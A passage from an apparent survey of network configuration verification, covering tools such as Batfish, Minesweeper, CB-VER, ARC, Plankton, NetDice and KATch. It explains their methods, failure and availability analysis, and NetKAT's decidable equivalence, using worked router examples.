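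Brown and colleagues replaced the Datalog rules with ordinary Java code that controls the order of the computation. The code assigns colours to the routers so that no two neighbours share one, and lets only one colour exchange routes at a time. It also records when each announcement arrived, since real routers use arrival time to break ties. If a network still doesn't settle, Batfish reports this. To analyse the finished data plane, they replaced the solver with BDDs. Generating the data plane became about 1,000 times faster and verifying it about ten times faster, so Batfish can now analyse networks of thousands of devices in minutes. But Datalog had recorded the origin of every route automatically, so without it they had to write new code to explain violations.

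The BDD engine also handles stateful firewalls better than header space analysis does. Batfish first computes which packets can cross the firewall from the inside, and therefore which connections could be open. It then analyses the opposite direction, adding paths for replies to those connections.

Fixing the order makes results repeatable, which engineers need when comparing two versions of a configuration. However, for a pair of border routers like those in DISAGREE, each simulation reaches only one of the two stable states, and the real network may settle in the other.

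### Reasoning about every environment

Simulation can't cover all the environments of even a moderately large network. Forty links that can each be up or down give 2⁴⁰ combinations, more than a trillion, before counting the announcements that outside networks might make.

Beckett, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification*, avoid simulation altogether. Their tool, Minesweeper, writes a logical formula *N* for the conditions that every stable state must satisfy. If *P* is the property that the operator wants, Minesweeper gives an SMT solver the formula

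*N* ∧ ¬*P*.

A solution is a stable state that violates the property, together with the packet and the environment that lead to it. If there is no solution, every stable state satisfies the property.

Most of the formula concerns announcements, which Minesweeper represents as records with variables for the length of the address prefix, the preference, the path length and whether the announcement exists. Each link has a variable for whether it has failed. Suppose a filter on R1 blocks some routes from R2 and gives the others a preference of 120. If R2 has sent a record, the link is up and the filter lets the route through, R1 receives the record with preference 120. Otherwise, it receives nothing. The route R1 selects must equal one of the records it has received and be at least as good as all the others. Records from outside networks have no constraints, so the solver can try any announcement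 those networks could make.

For the three-site company, *P* would be that no packet from the head office reaches the door controllers. With the ACL corrected, the solver would find the exposure that a snapshot missed. It would return a packet addressed to 10.3.9.0/24 and an environment in which the link between R2 and R3 has failed.

The formula must include all the announcements at once because they affect each other. Beckett and colleagues show this with a different network, in which R1 connects to the outside network N1, R2 connects to N2 and N3, and R3 gets its outside routes from R1. R1 prefers routes through N2, then N1, then N3. R2 prefers N3, then N2, then N1. All three outside networks announce a route to the same destination, and the operator wants R3's traffic to leave through N1. The verdict depends on how many of the paths an analysis takes into account:

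| Paths considered | What R1 does | Does R3's traffic use N1? |
|---|---|---|
| from N1 | takes N1's route, the only one it has | yes |
| from N1 and N2 | learns N2's route from R2 and prefers it | no |
| from N1, N2 and N3 | never learns N2's route, because R2 prefers N3's; ranks N1 above N3 | yes |

Only the last row is correct, and an analysis that stops at the first row is right by luck. If N3 withdrew its announcement, as in the second row, R3's traffic would move to N2 even though nobody had changed R1 or R3. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so checking them one by one is impractical. Minesweeper's formula instead has constraints for each router and link, and the solver computes how they interact.

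Beckett and colleagues ran Minesweeper on 152 networks belonging to a large cloud provider, with 2 to 25 routers each. The networks had been in operation for years, so the easy errors had probably gone. The researchers did not have the operator's specifications and checked four properties that they expected such networks to have. They found 120 violations:

| Property | Violations | Typical cause |
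|---|---|---|
| Every router can reach the management addresses, whatever outsiders announce | 67 | an outside network can announce the same address and attract the traffic |
| Routers with the same role behave in the same way | 29 | one router's ACL has an extra or a missing entry |
| ACLs drop traffic only at the edge of the network | 24 | the network carries traffic further than necessary before dropping it |
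| A single link failure does not change which routers can reach each other | 0 | |

The 67 hijacks are the most worrying because engineers use the management addresses to log into the routers. They are also the hardest to find by simulation, since someone would have to think to include the hostile announcement. Most of the 24 violations in the third row caused only inefficiency, so the total of 120 overstates the number of serious faults.

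Each check on these networks took less than 1.5 seconds. In artificial data centres with up to 405 routers, the slowest checks took just under five minutes. This speed depends on simplifying the formula first. Minesweeper considers one packet at a time, so it only needs announcements that cover that packet's destination. The destination and the prefix length together determine the announced prefix, so the formula can leave out 32 bits for every announcement. This change alone made the solver more than 200 times faster on average. However, considering only one packet makes some features take more computation. When the routers inside a network use BGP among themselves, Minesweeper has to add another copy of the network for each of them to work out how they reach one another.

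### When there is no stable state

Beckett and colleagues point out that if *N* ∧ ¬*P* has no solution, either every stable state has the property or the network has no stable state.

In the ring of three nodes, *N* has no solution, so *N* ∧ ¬*P* has none either, whatever *P* is. A verifier of this kind would therefore prove both that node 1 can always reach the origin and that it never can. An operator could try to guard against this by giving the solver *N* alone, but a solution would show only that the network has a stable state in some environment, perhaps one in which a broken link has removed the conflict. To trust the original proof, the operator would need to know that a stable state exists in every environment, which is much harder for a solver to check.

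Even if a stable state exists, the routers may take a long time to reach it. Griffin and colleagues' NAUGHTY GADGET has a single stable state but can oscillate for any length of time before it settles. Minesweeper's guarantees don't apply during this period or during the short disturbance after an ordinary change, when packets may loop or disappear.

### Larger networks

As a network grows, a formula for the whole network eventually becomes too large to solve in a reasonable time. Alberdingk Thijm, Beckett and colleagues tried to verify a route filter this way in *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), and the solver had not finished after two hours on a data centre with only 80 routers.

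In *S2*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that recent algorithms running on a single server can handle several thousand switches, but large providers' data centres commonly have more than 10,000 switches or a billion routes. *S2* therefore divides the model of the network among several servers.

Another response is to divide the proof so that the solver checks one router or link at a time. The operator must supply, for each router, a local specification of the routes it may hold, and the verifier must show that these specifications together imply the property.

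Tang, Beckett and colleagues (2022), in *LIGHTYEAR*, apply this to a common requirement. A company buys internet access from two providers, ISP1 and ISP2, and must not pass ISP1's routes on to ISP2, or it would end up carrying traffic between them. Operators usually prevent this with a tag. The router facing ISP1 attaches the tag 100:1 to every route it receives from there, and the router facing ISP2 refuses to send out any route with that tag. The local specification for all the routers and links in between is

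FromISP1(*r*) ⇒ 100:1 ∈ tags(*r*),

which means that any route *r* from ISP1 has the tag. FromISP1 is a marker that exists only in the proof. Lightyear generates a check for each filter:

1. Whatever route ISP1 sends, the filter that receives it produces a route satisfying the rule.
2. If a route satisfies the rule when it enters any other filter inside the network, it still does when it leaves.
3. If a route satisfies the rule and the filter facing ISP2 lets it out, it did not come from ISP1.

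An engineer checking by hand could easily forget the second item, but a single router that strips tags would break the arrangement. If a check fails, the operator also knows which filter is at fault.

Each router's check relies on its neighbours obeying the rule, and their checks rely on that router obeying it. This circular reasoning is sound for a rule about what must never happen. The network starts without any routes from ISP1, so nothing violates the rule. For a first violation to occur, a filter would have to turn a route that obeys the rule into one that doesn't, and the checks exclude this. Link failures don't affect this result, because losing an announcement can't create a forbidden one.

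The number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of routers and links. At the time of the paper, a large cloud provider had been using Lightyear for six months on a network with hundreds of routers and tens of thousands of BGP connections, and had used it to find and fix bugs.

### Circular reasoning

The same argument fails for something that must eventually happen. Suppose that routers X and Y are connected to each other and that neither has any other link to a certain destination. The local specification for each is "has a route to the destination". If Y has a route, it announces it to X, so X has one. If X has a route, then by the same reasoning so does Y. Both local checks succeed, although neither router has a route or ever will. (In practice BGP lists the networks along each path and rejects loops, but simplified models often leave this list out.)

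Alberdingk Thijm and colleagues show that the most natural local check has this flaw. Let *A(x)* be the set of routes that router *x* may hold in a stable state according to its specification. Let *n₁*, ..., *nₖ* be its neighbours, *fᵢ* the effect of the filters on the link from *nᵢ*, and init(*x*) the route that *x* originates, if any. The symbol ⊕ selects the better of two routes. The check is that

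for all *s₁* in *A(n₁)*, ..., *sₖ* in *A(nₖ)*: *f₁*(*s₁*) ⊕ ... ⊕ *fₖ*(*sₖ*) ⊕ init(*x*) is in *A(x)*.

Every router can pass this check while the specifications exclude the state that the network actually reaches.

Lightyear avoids circular reasoning by having the operator specify a path. To prove that a customer's routes reach ISP2, it uses the operator's list of routers that should pass them on. It checks each step along this path, assuming that the customer announces its routes. It also checks that no other route can interfere. For example, if a router on the path preferred another route to the customer's addresses, tagged 100:1, it would drop the customer's own route, and the filter facing ISP2 would block the replacement.

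Timepiece, Alberdingk Thijm and colleagues' tool, adds time to the specifications. *A(x, t)* is the set of routes that *x* may hold after *t* rounds of announcements. The solver must prove that init(*x*) is in *A(x, 0)*, and that if all the neighbours hold routes allowed at time *t*, then *x* will hold a route allowed at time *t* + 1. For X and Y, the operator would have to name the round in which each first has a route. Each can have one only in a later round than the other, so no choice of rounds passes the checks. In the test of route filters, Timepiece verified a data centre with 2,000 routers in 2.37 minutes on a 96-core machine. However, the operator must specify, at least roughly, when routes will arrive, and the proof assumes that all routers act in step.

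Zhang, Alberdingk Thijm and colleagues (2026), in *CB-VER*, remove both requirements. The operator supplies two sets for each router *v*. *I(v)* contains every route the router might hold at any time, and *Q(v)* contains those it might hold once routing has settled. If *Y(v)* is the set of routes with the desired property, the solver considers five conditions:

| Applies to | Condition |
|---|---|
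| every router *v* | init(*v*) is in *I(v)* |
| every link from *u* to *v* | if *u* holds a route in *I(u)* and *v* one in *I(v)*, then *v* still holds a route in *I(v)* after hearing from *u* |
| every router *v* | every route in *Q(v)* is in *Y(v)* |
| a root *v* | *v* starts in *Q(v)*, and no announcement allowed by its neighbours' *I* can move it out |
| a supporting link from *u* to *v* | if *u* holds a route in *Q(u)*, then *v* holds one in *Q(v)* after hearing from *u*, whatever route in *I(v)* it held before |

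The first three conditions must hold everywhere. CB-VER uses the other two to identify which routers are roots and which links are supporting links. It then checks that supporting links lead from some root to every other router. X and Y fail this test because, although the links between them are supporting links, neither router is a root and no chain of supporting links reaches them from one.

In the paper's main example, router A originates a route, B and C pass it on to E, and E gives routes from B a preference of 300 and routes from C a preference of 100. The links from B and C both support the property that E has some route. Only the link from B supports the property that E's path avoids C. C's announcement may arrive first, and E will then use that route for a while, but E will switch to B's route whatever route it had before. E is therefore still connected to A through B, and the proof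 succeeds without any statement about timing.

The researchers proved this method sound in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The result holds even when announcements are late, lost or out of order, provided that every router and link keeps working and up-to-date announcements continue to get through. CB-VER can fail to prove a true property, but the paper shows that this does not happen when the protocol's preferences are sufficiently regular.

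CB-VER also handles networks that never settle on a single route. In the ring of three nodes, the origin is a root, and its links support the claim that each node has some route, because a node with a direct path always has a route to choose. So CB-VER can prove that node 1 keeps a route to the origin while the nodes go on switching. It would not prove the false claim that node 1 never has one.

In tests on artificial data centres with 2,000 routers, CB-VER verified all four properties that Zhang and colleagues tried, each in less than 20 minutes. Their own version of Minesweeper failed to verify one of these properties for 180 routers in 24 hours, though it used one processor and CB-VER used 16. The specifications were short, at 22 to 61 lines of code per property, because routers with the same role can share one, but some took two or three attempts to get right.

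A wrong local specification can make a proof fail, but it can't make a false property pass, because the solver also checks the specifications. The operator still has to decide where the property should hold, and this choice affected the results for Internet2, which has over 100,000 lines of configuration. CB-VER found four violations of two rules about which routes the network may accept or announce. Timepiece found none, because its specifications left out some of the locations. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the four violations by reading the configurations, but caution that other restrictions in the live network may prevent the violations from causing harm.

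## Link failures, probabilities and traffic load

CB-VER's proofs assume that every router and link keeps working. In a large network some link is often down, so operators also want guarantees that allow for failures. Let *X* be the set of failed links, and φ(*X*) the statement that traffic from *a* reaches *b* once routing has settled. An operator might want any of these guarantees:

| Guarantee | Statement |
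|---|---|
| Tolerance of *k* failures | φ(*X*) holds for every *X* of at most *k* links |
| Availability | the probability that φ(*X*) holds is at least *p* |
| No overload | for every *X* of at most *k* links, no working link has to carry more than its capacity |

Availability and tolerance of link failures are easy to confuse. If a single link joins two halves of a network and is down 0.001% of the time, the availability is 99.999%, yet the network can't tolerate one failure. In a network of 1,000 links, each down 0.1% of the time independently of the others, a proof for up to two failures (*k* = 2) covers only 92% of the time. To cover 99.99% of the time, the proof would have to allow six failures.

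### Tolerating any *k* failures

With 1,000 links and at most two failures, there are 1 + 1,000 + 499,500 = 500,501 cases. With six failures there are more than 10¹⁵. A simulator such as Batfish has to compute a data plane for each case.

*Fast Control Plane Analysis Using an Abstract Representation* (Gember-Jacobson, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2016) presents ARC, a tool that analyses a network's control plane without computing data planes. ARC builds one directed graph for each pair of source and destination subnets. The nodes represent the routing processes on each router, and an edge means that traffic could flow from one process to the next. ARC leaves out an edge if an ACL or a route filter blocks the traffic there. The graph contains exactly the paths that the network would use under some set of failures.

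For traffic from the head office to ordinary addresses at the branch, the graph has two paths with no link in common, R1 → R2 → R3 and R1 → R3. By Menger's theorem, the largest number of such paths equals the smallest number of links whose removal separates the two ends. ARC gives edges between routers a capacity of 1 and edges inside a router unlimited capacity, then computes the maximum flow, which is 2 here. These addresses therefore stay reachable from the head office after any single link failure. The same calculation gives the answer for every number of failures *k*, and its running time is polynomial in the size of the graph.

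The ACL removes the edge from R2 to R3 for traffic to the door controllers, but the edge from R1 to R3 remains. Because a path exists, ARC can determine without simulating failures that some failure exposes the door controllers.

Some errors appear only after more than one failure. In an example from Gember-Jacobson and colleagues, a company uses ACLs on router D to block traffic from one subnet to another. It then buys a startup and connects the two networks, which gives the traffic a new path. This path also goes through D, so the ACLs still block the traffic. If two particular links to D both fail, however, the traffic goes around D and gets through. An operator who simulated failures one at a time would not have found the error.

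ARC checked 314 data-centre networks belonging to a large online service provider. In 99% of them, checking failure tolerance for all the traffic took less than a second, after up to 12 seconds to build the graphs. None of the networks had more than a few tens of routers. ARC leaves out internal BGP (iBGP), which a network's own routers use to pass on routes they have learned from outside. If an operator ranks BGP routes by preference rather than path length, ARC can determine which paths are possible but not which one the network will choose. Beckett and colleagues add that ARC does not cover every announcement that outside networks might make.

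*Tiramisu* (Abhashkumar, Gember-Jacobson and Akella, 2020) describes a subtler problem with ARC. In its example, routers A and D run both OSPF and BGP over the link between them, and ARC draws a separate edge for each protocol. ARC calculates that three edges must fail to separate D from A, and therefore that the network survives any two link failures. But a break in the one physical link between A and D removes two of those edges, so the network survives only one failure.

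Tiramisu adds the physical connections and virtual local networks to the graph and records which routing processes depend on them, so it can also handle iBGP. For example, router C might learn from its iBGP neighbour B how to reach an outside router, E, and use OSPF to find a path to B. If the direct link from C to B fails, OSPF sends the traffic through D instead. D has never learned a route to E, so it drops the traffic, even though every router on the path is working.

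Tiramisu searches the graph to check whether a path exists, solves an integer linear program (an optimisation problem with whole-number variables) to check failure tolerance, and simulates the routing when the exact path matters. In tests by Abhashkumar and colleagues, each kind of check took less than 0.1 seconds on complex networks and less than 2.2 seconds on large ones. The tests included 34 data-centre networks run by Microsoft, according to USENIX's *Errata Slip* (2020). However, no known algorithm solves every integer program quickly, so Tiramisu lacks ARC's guarantee of polynomial time.

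*Plankton* (Prabhu, Chou and colleagues, 2019) uses a model checker, a program that explores every sequence of events a system could go through. It enumerates failures, but it groups links that play the same role and tries only one from each group, regrouping the links after each failure. In data centres with a regular layout, turning this grouping off made a check for loops 15 times slower.

Even for a fixed set of failures, routers may receive announcements in many different orders. Prabhu and colleagues prove that Plankton can ignore most of these orders. Any stable state that the network could reach when links fail partway through is also reachable if those links fail before routing starts. Some sequence of events always reaches that state without any router changing its first choice of route. Plankton can therefore abandon a sequence as soon as a router would have to change its route.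 In DISAGREE, this leaves two sequences, one for each stable state.

Prabhu and colleagues compared Plankton with ARC by checking whether all parts of a network could reach each other:

| Network and tool | No failures | Up to one | Up to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data centre, 125 devices: ARC | 4,848 s | 5,097 s | 4,956 s |
| Artificial data centre, 125 devices: Plankton | 1.9 s | 9.3 s | 159 s |
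| Internet provider's topology, 108 devices: ARC | 41.6 s | 40.5 s | 38.8 s |
| Internet provider's topology, 108 devices: Plankton | 1.1 s | 2.8 s | 107 s |

ARC takes about the same time however many failures it has to cover. Plankton is much faster than ARC when only one failure is allowed, but allowing a second makes it 17 times slower in the data centre and 38 times slower on the provider's less regular network, where ARC is then faster. Prabhu and colleagues suspect that ARC is slow in the data centre because it builds a graph for every pair of subnets, and they see no fundamental reason it could not be faster. Minesweeper completed a two-failure check only on the smallest data centre.

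The Plankton paper treats the tool's slowdown as failures increase as a minor concern, since most real checks involve only a few failures. That is reasonable for the networks it tested, but less so for a network of 1,000 links that has to meet a 99.99% target. Plankton also can't model BGP spreading traffic over several routes at once, and users have to enter any external announcements by hand.

### Availability as a probability

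A service-level agreement, the contract between a provider and its customer, may promise that a connection will work for a certain percentage of the time. "Four nines", or 99.99%, allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. To check such a promise, a verifier needs the sum

P = Σ Pr(*X*) · [φ(*X*)]

over every possible set *X* of failed links, where [φ(*X*)] is 1 if the traffic arrives and 0 if it does not. For 1,000 links the sum has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ terms.

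NetDice, a tool from ETH Zurich, settles large groups of these terms together. Steffen (2020), in *NetDice verifies your SLAs using probabilistic analysis*, explains that it looks for "cold edges", which are links whose failure provably cannot change whether the property holds. In the three-site network, suppose each link is down 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, and the property is that the head office can reach the branch. The calculation then has three steps:

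1. With all the links up, traffic goes through R2. The direct link from R1 to R3 is cold, so the traffic arrives whether or not that link works. This covers a probability of 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998001.
2. If the link from R1 to R2 fails, traffic takes the direct link, and the link from R2 to R3 becomes cold. This adds 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999.
3. If the link from R1 to R2 works but the one from R2 to R3 fails, traffic again needs the direct link. This adds 0.999 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.000998.

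The total is 0.999998. The unexamined cases have a combined probability of about 0.000002, so the true availability must lie between 0.999998 and 1. If the operator needs an answer to within 0.0001, the tool can stop here.

Under OSPF, an unused link is cold because losing it can't make any other path cheaper. Under BGP, an unused link may still matter, for example if its failure changes the cost of reaching a border router and therefore which exit traffic takes. NetDice therefore has to prove that a link is cold under the protocols in use. According to Steffen, it can check 99.99% targets within minutes on networks with hundreds of links, though it supports only a limited set of protocols and configurations.

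### Failures with a common cause

Multiplying the probabilities of two failures is correct only if the failures are independent. Take two separate paths that each fail with probability 0.001. If they are independent, both fail with probability 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or about 32 seconds a year. Now add a single event, with probability 0.0001, that cuts both paths, such as a digger severing a duct that holds both cables. The probability of losing both becomes

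0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000101.

This is about 100 times higher, just high enough that the network misses a four-nines target it had seemed to meet easily. Halving the failure rate of each path would barely reduce the total, because the shared event accounts for 99% of it.

On Sprint's internet backbone, almost 30% of unplanned failures affected several links at once, most likely because of faults in routers or optical equipment. Engineers call links that share a cause of failure a shared-risk link group. *Probabilistic Shared Risk Link Groups Modeling Correlated Resource Failures Caused by Disasters* (Vass, Tapolcai and colleagues, 2021) attaches probabilities to these groups to model disasters that damage many links together.

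NetDice can model correlated failures, but the operator has to supply the groups and their probabilities. Router configurations don't record where the cables run, so a verifier can't tell from them whether two links share a duct. The probabilities are also hard to estimate. If repairing a duct takes ten hours, a 0.0001 probability that it is out of service corresponds to one accident in about eleven years, and few operators will have enough records to distinguish that from one in five years or one in thirty.

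Shared risks also weaken a guarantee about *k* failures, because a proof for *k* = 1 does not cover an accident that cuts two links. The operator should count accidents instead of links, but ARC's flow calculation then no longer gives the right number, for the same reason that it failed when OSPF and BGP shared a link.

### Enough capacity after a failure

Suppose two 100 Gb/s links join the same pair of sites and each carries 60 Gb/s. If one fails, the sites are still connected, so a reachability check for *k* = 1 succeeds. But 120 Gb/s must now cross a 100 Gb/s link, which will drop at least a sixth of the traffic.

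QARC, Alibaba's YU (2024) and Microsoft's Raha (2025) are tools for analysing traffic load under failures. If *d(s, t)* is the traffic that site *s* sends to site *t*, the load on link *l* is

load(*l*, *X*) = Σ *d(s, t)* · share(*l*, *s*, *t*, *X*),

where share is the fraction of that traffic that crosses *l* when the links in *X* have failed. The sum runs over all pairs of sites. The task is then to search for a set *X* of at most *k* links that makes the load on some working link exceed its capacity. Any such set is a counterexample.

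ARC's graphs are not enough for this, because the load on a link depends on which paths the traffic takes and how it divides between them. A verifier can't treat each class of packets separately, as reachability tools do, since many small flows may together fill a link. It also can't save time by testing only the largest sets of failures. A second failure may cut off some of the traffic that the first one diverted, so the worst case for *k* = 2 may involve just one failure.

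The demands *d(s, t)* are also uncertain. If routing does not react to congestion, an operator can be safe by assuming that every demand is at its peak. But peaks seldom coincide, so the operator may pay for capacity that the network never uses. *Probabilistic Analysis of Network Availability* (2022) instead presents a tool, Pita, that estimates the probability of overload, taking into account both failures and changes in traffic.

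For the two parallel links, suppose each is down 0.1% of the time, and that the total traffic never exceeds 200 Gb/s but is above 100 Gb/s for 30% of the time. If failures and traffic are all independent, the probabilities are:

| Links working | Probability | Probability of enough capacity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.998001 | 1 | 0.998001 |
| one | 0.001998 | 0.7 | 0.001399 |
| neither | 0.000001 | 0 | 0 |

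The two sites are connected 99.9999% of the time but have enough capacity only 99.94% of the time, which leaves more than five hours a year of overload or disconnection. A check of connectivity alone would show the network easily meeting a target of 99.99% availability.

For a whole network, this calculation is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Pita therefore uses random sampling to approximate the answer. Treating traffic and failures as independent can also bias the estimate. About 20% of the failures on Sprint's backbone happened during scheduled maintenance, and if operators plan that work for quiet hours, the estimate will be too pessimistic. It would be too optimistic if a large public event increased traffic and also strained equipment.

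### Between two stable states

All these calculations assume that routing has already settled after a failure. Prabhu and colleagues note that Plankton does not check for temporary loops, and that no other configuration verifier did at the time.

The three-site network can produce such a loop. When the link from R2 to R3 breaks, R2 detects the failure first and calculates that its best remaining path to the branch goes through R1. Until R1 is notified and updates its own table, it keeps sending traffic for the branch to R2, which sends it back. Each packet may cross the link between R1 and R2 dozens of times before its hop limit runs out, so even a modest amount of traffic can fill the link and delay unrelated packets. The loop may last less than a second, but it uses up part of the 53 minutes of downtime that a four-nines agreement allows, and a calculation based only on stable states does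 not count it.

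## Network languages in which equivalence can be decided

CB-VER can fail to prove a true property, so when a proof fails, the operator cannot tell whether the fault is in the network or in the proof. Some verifiers avoid this by restricting the language for describing networks. A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm always stops and gives the right answer. Whether an arbitrary program will halt is undecidable, so a tool that analyses arbitrary programs must sometimes run forever, return "unknown" or be wrong. In a language with fewer features, questions about programs can become decidable, though answering them may still take a long time.

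### NetKAT

*NetKAT* (Anderson, Foster and colleagues, 2014) presents a data-plane language in which program equivalence can be decided. A packet is a record of fields and their values, and two of the fields, `sw` and `pt`, hold the packet's current switch and port. A program takes one packet and returns a set of packets, which is empty if the network drops the packet.

| Program | What it returns for a packet |
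|---|---|
| `drop` | nothing |
| `skip` | the packet unchanged |
| `f = v` | the packet if field `f` has the value `v`, otherwise nothing |
| `f ≠ v` | the packet if `f` has any other value, otherwise nothing |
| `f ← v` | the packet with `f` set to `v` |
| `p + q` | everything that `p` returns and everything that `q` returns |
| `p ; q` | the results of running `q` on each packet that `p` returns |
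| `p*` | the results of running `p` zero times, once, twice and so on |
| `dup` | the packet, after adding a copy to a record of its journey |

Take the three-site network with the corrected ACL on R2. Suppose that all traffic is bound for the branch, and that the field `dst` is either `doors`, for the door controllers, or `staff`, for the other machines there. Port 2 on each router leads towards the branch. The policy *p* describes what the routers do, and the topology *t* moves packets along the links:

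```
p = (sw=R1 ; pt←2) + (sw=R2 ; dst≠doors ; pt←2) + (sw=R3 ; pt←2)
t = (sw=R1 ; pt=2 ; sw←R2 ; pt←1) + (sw=R2 ; pt=2 ; sw←R3 ; pt←1)
```

One hop is `p ; t`, and the star allows any number of hops. Let `in` be `sw=R1 ; pt=1 ; dst=doors` and `out` be `sw=R3 ; pt=2`. No packet from the head office reaches the door controllers exactly when

```
in ; (p ; t)* ; p ; out  ≡  drop
```

With no hops, the packet is still at R1, so `out` rejects it. After one hop it is at R2, where the test `dst≠doors` drops it. The left side therefore returns nothing, and the equation holds. If `in` has `dst=staff` instead, two hops bring the packet to R3 and `out` accepts it. The equation then fails, which proves that staff machines are reachable.

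An operator can also use equations to compare two configurations. Suppose the operator wants to move the filter from R2 to R1. The old and new programs are equivalent for traffic entering at the head office, but not for traffic entering at the data centre, which never passes through R1. A verifier would give as a counterexample a packet travelling from the data centre to the door controllers.

Other requirements can also be expressed as equivalences. *q* allows everything *p* does if `p + q ≡ q`. Two customers who share switches are isolated if `p₁* + p₂* ≡ (p₁ + p₂)*`, since the right side also includes paths that begin in one customer's network and continue in the other's. The `dup` operator controls how detailed the comparison is. Without it, a network that sends traffic through R2 is equivalent to one that delivers the same packets over the direct line, but adding a `dup` at every hop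 makes the two differ.

### Why equivalence is decidable

NetKAT has a set of axioms for rewriting one program into another. For example, setting a field to *v* and then testing that it equals *v* is the same as just setting it. Testing that a field has two different values is the same as `drop`, and `p*` is the same as `skip + p ; p*`. *MatchKAT* (2021) defines such a theory as sound if any two programs it proves equal always behave the same way, and as complete if it can prove equal any two programs that always behave the same way. Anderson and colleagues proved that NetKAT's axioms are sound and complete.

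Completeness gives a simple but impractically slow decision procedure. One search goes through all possible proofs for one that shows the two programs are equivalent, while another looks for a packet journey that only one of the programs allows. Either a proof or a difference must exist, so one of the searches eventually succeeds.

A practical procedure converts both programs into finite-state automata and runs them side by side. For each pair of states and each packet, it checks that both automata produce the same output, then adds the pairs of states that follow to those it must check. It stops when it finds a difference or has no new combinations to try. Moeller, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) explain in *KATch* that this works because NetKAT only compares fields with constants and only sets them to constants. For example, a program that keeps switching a field between 0 and 1 can produce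 infinitely many packet journeys using only those two values.

Deciding whether two NetKAT programs are equivalent is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can do it with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the programs, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Real networks are often easier. *Guarded Kleene Algebra with Tests* (2021) reports that an existing procedure scaled almost linearly on networks with thousands of nodes and links. It attributes this to the programs people write for networks, which need only "if-then-else" and "while" instead of unrestricted choice and repetition. The equivalence of such programs can be decided in almost linear time.

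### KATch

KATch, Moeller and colleagues' verifier, processes packets in sets, which it stores in decision diagrams similar to BDDs, except that a node tests a whole field and can have many branches. A second kind of diagram represents what happens to packets between one `dup` and the next, and it keeps the tests and changes for each field together. KATch can combine two steps field by field, because once it has processed a field in the first step, it knows the value that the second step will receive. Frenetic, the earlier NetKAT verifier, puts all the changes at the ends of its diagrams, and these diagrams can grow exponentially when it combines them. If two programs differ, KATch can work backwards to find all the input packets that cause the difference.

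Moeller and colleagues tested KATch on 261 published network topologies, for which they generated shortest-path routes. These are some of the times in seconds:

| Network | One pair: Frenetic | One pair: KATch | All pairs: APKeep | All pairs: KATch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belnet | 3.19 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Cogentco | 18,911 | 0.53 | 2.67 | 0.98 |
| Kentucky Data Link (754 nodes) | out of memory | 9.87 | 110.92 | 19.44 |

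KATch took about half a second to complete a check on Cogentco that took Frenetic more than five hours. The comparison with APKeep is less conclusive, as Moeller and colleagues warn. The tests did not use APKeep's special support for address prefixes, ACLs, address translation and incremental updates. KATch solves a more general problem, so even similar times are a good result for it.

An artificial test of how KATch handles repetition uses a program that treats 100 one-bit fields as a binary number and adds one to it. KATch checked whether repeating the program can turn all zeros into all ones. This takes about 10³⁰ repetitions, but KATch confirmed in under a minute that it is possible, by doubling the number of repetitions covered at each stage.

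Even when equivalence is decidable, a tool that checks it can be wrong. When Moeller and colleagues compared KATch with Frenetic on hundreds of thousands of random pairs of programs, they found a bug in Frenetic. They also had to correct a procedure in the appendix of their own paper, along with the theorem and proof of its correctness. Users also need to account for KATch's assumption that every field can have values that don't appear in the programs. For a one-bit field, KATch therefore does not treat `f = 0` and `f ≠ 1` as equivalent unless the user first restricts the field to 0 and 1.

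### Adding probability, weights and memory

A load balancer sends each packet along only one path, but `p + q` sends a copy through both *p* and *q*. A probabilistic version of NetKAT adds an operator that runs *p* with a given probability and *q* otherwise. If a balancer splits traffic equally between two paths and a faulty filter blocks one of them, a reachability check still succeeds, but the probabilistic program gives a delivery probability of one half.

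If the program keeps no record of each packet's journey, the number of possible states is finite, and a verifier can find the probabilities by solving linear equations. A program that uses `dup` does keep these records, and they can grow without limit. No algorithm can then answer every question about such programs in all cases, which is the subject of *Undecidable Problems for Probabilistic Network Programming*. *Weighted NetKAT* (2026) attaches quantities, which could stand for costs or delays, to packet journeys. It proves that an algorithm can decide, for its automata, whether every journey stays within a limit *r* and whether some journey reaches at least *r*.

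A stateful firewall needs memory that lasts from one packet to the next. *Concurrent NetKAT* (2022) lets packets interact through shared state and still has sound and complete axioms. A memory of *n* bits can multiply the number of states by 2ⁿ, which makes checking slower, but the number stays finite. Unlimited memory can make equivalence undecidable, because a language with two unbounded counters can express any computation, including those for which halting is undecidable. *StacKAT* (2025) adds a single unlimited stack, which can represent the list of hops a packet carries. Equivalence remains decidable, though a second stack would make it undecidable.

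### P4 and programmable switches

A conventional switch can process packets only in a fixed set of ways. On a programmable switch, the operator also writes the program that processes packets, in a language such as P4. In a P4 program, a parser splits the incoming bits into headers, a series of tables processes them, and a deparser puts them back together. The program defines which fields each table matches and which actions it can take. The control plane supplies the tables' entries while the switch is running.

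This gives programmers new ways to make mistakes. In *Verifying Network Data Planes*, Foster lists reading data that the program never set, producing malformed packets, and failing to handle exceptions. To find such errors, a verifier can turn the program into a verification condition, a formula that is true for every input exactly when the program meets its specification.

For example, a switch should reduce a packet's hop limit by one. In a bug described by Tian, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Aquila*, the program copies the hop limit to a temporary variable and later copies it back, but a programmer has left out the subtraction in between:

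```
temp := ttl
          (missing: temp := temp - 1)
ttl  := temp
```

If the original value is *T*, the specification requires `ttl` to be *T* − 1 at the end. The verifier works backwards. Before the last line, `temp` must be *T* − 1, so before the first line `ttl` must be *T* − 1. But `ttl` starts as *T*, so the verification condition is *T* = *T* − 1, which is false for every packet. Restoring the missing line changes the condition to *T* − 1 = *T* − 1, which is always true. As in Minesweeper, an SMT solver then looks for values that make the condition false.

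Since P4 fields have fixed sizes, checking how a program without loops handles one packet is decidable, but the size of the formula makes it difficult. In a parser, IPv4 and IPv6 headers may each lead to a TCP or a UDP header. A verifier that treats every path separately has to include the TCP and UDP steps twice. In one of Alibaba's programs, this turned a parser with 30 states into a tree of 1,174.

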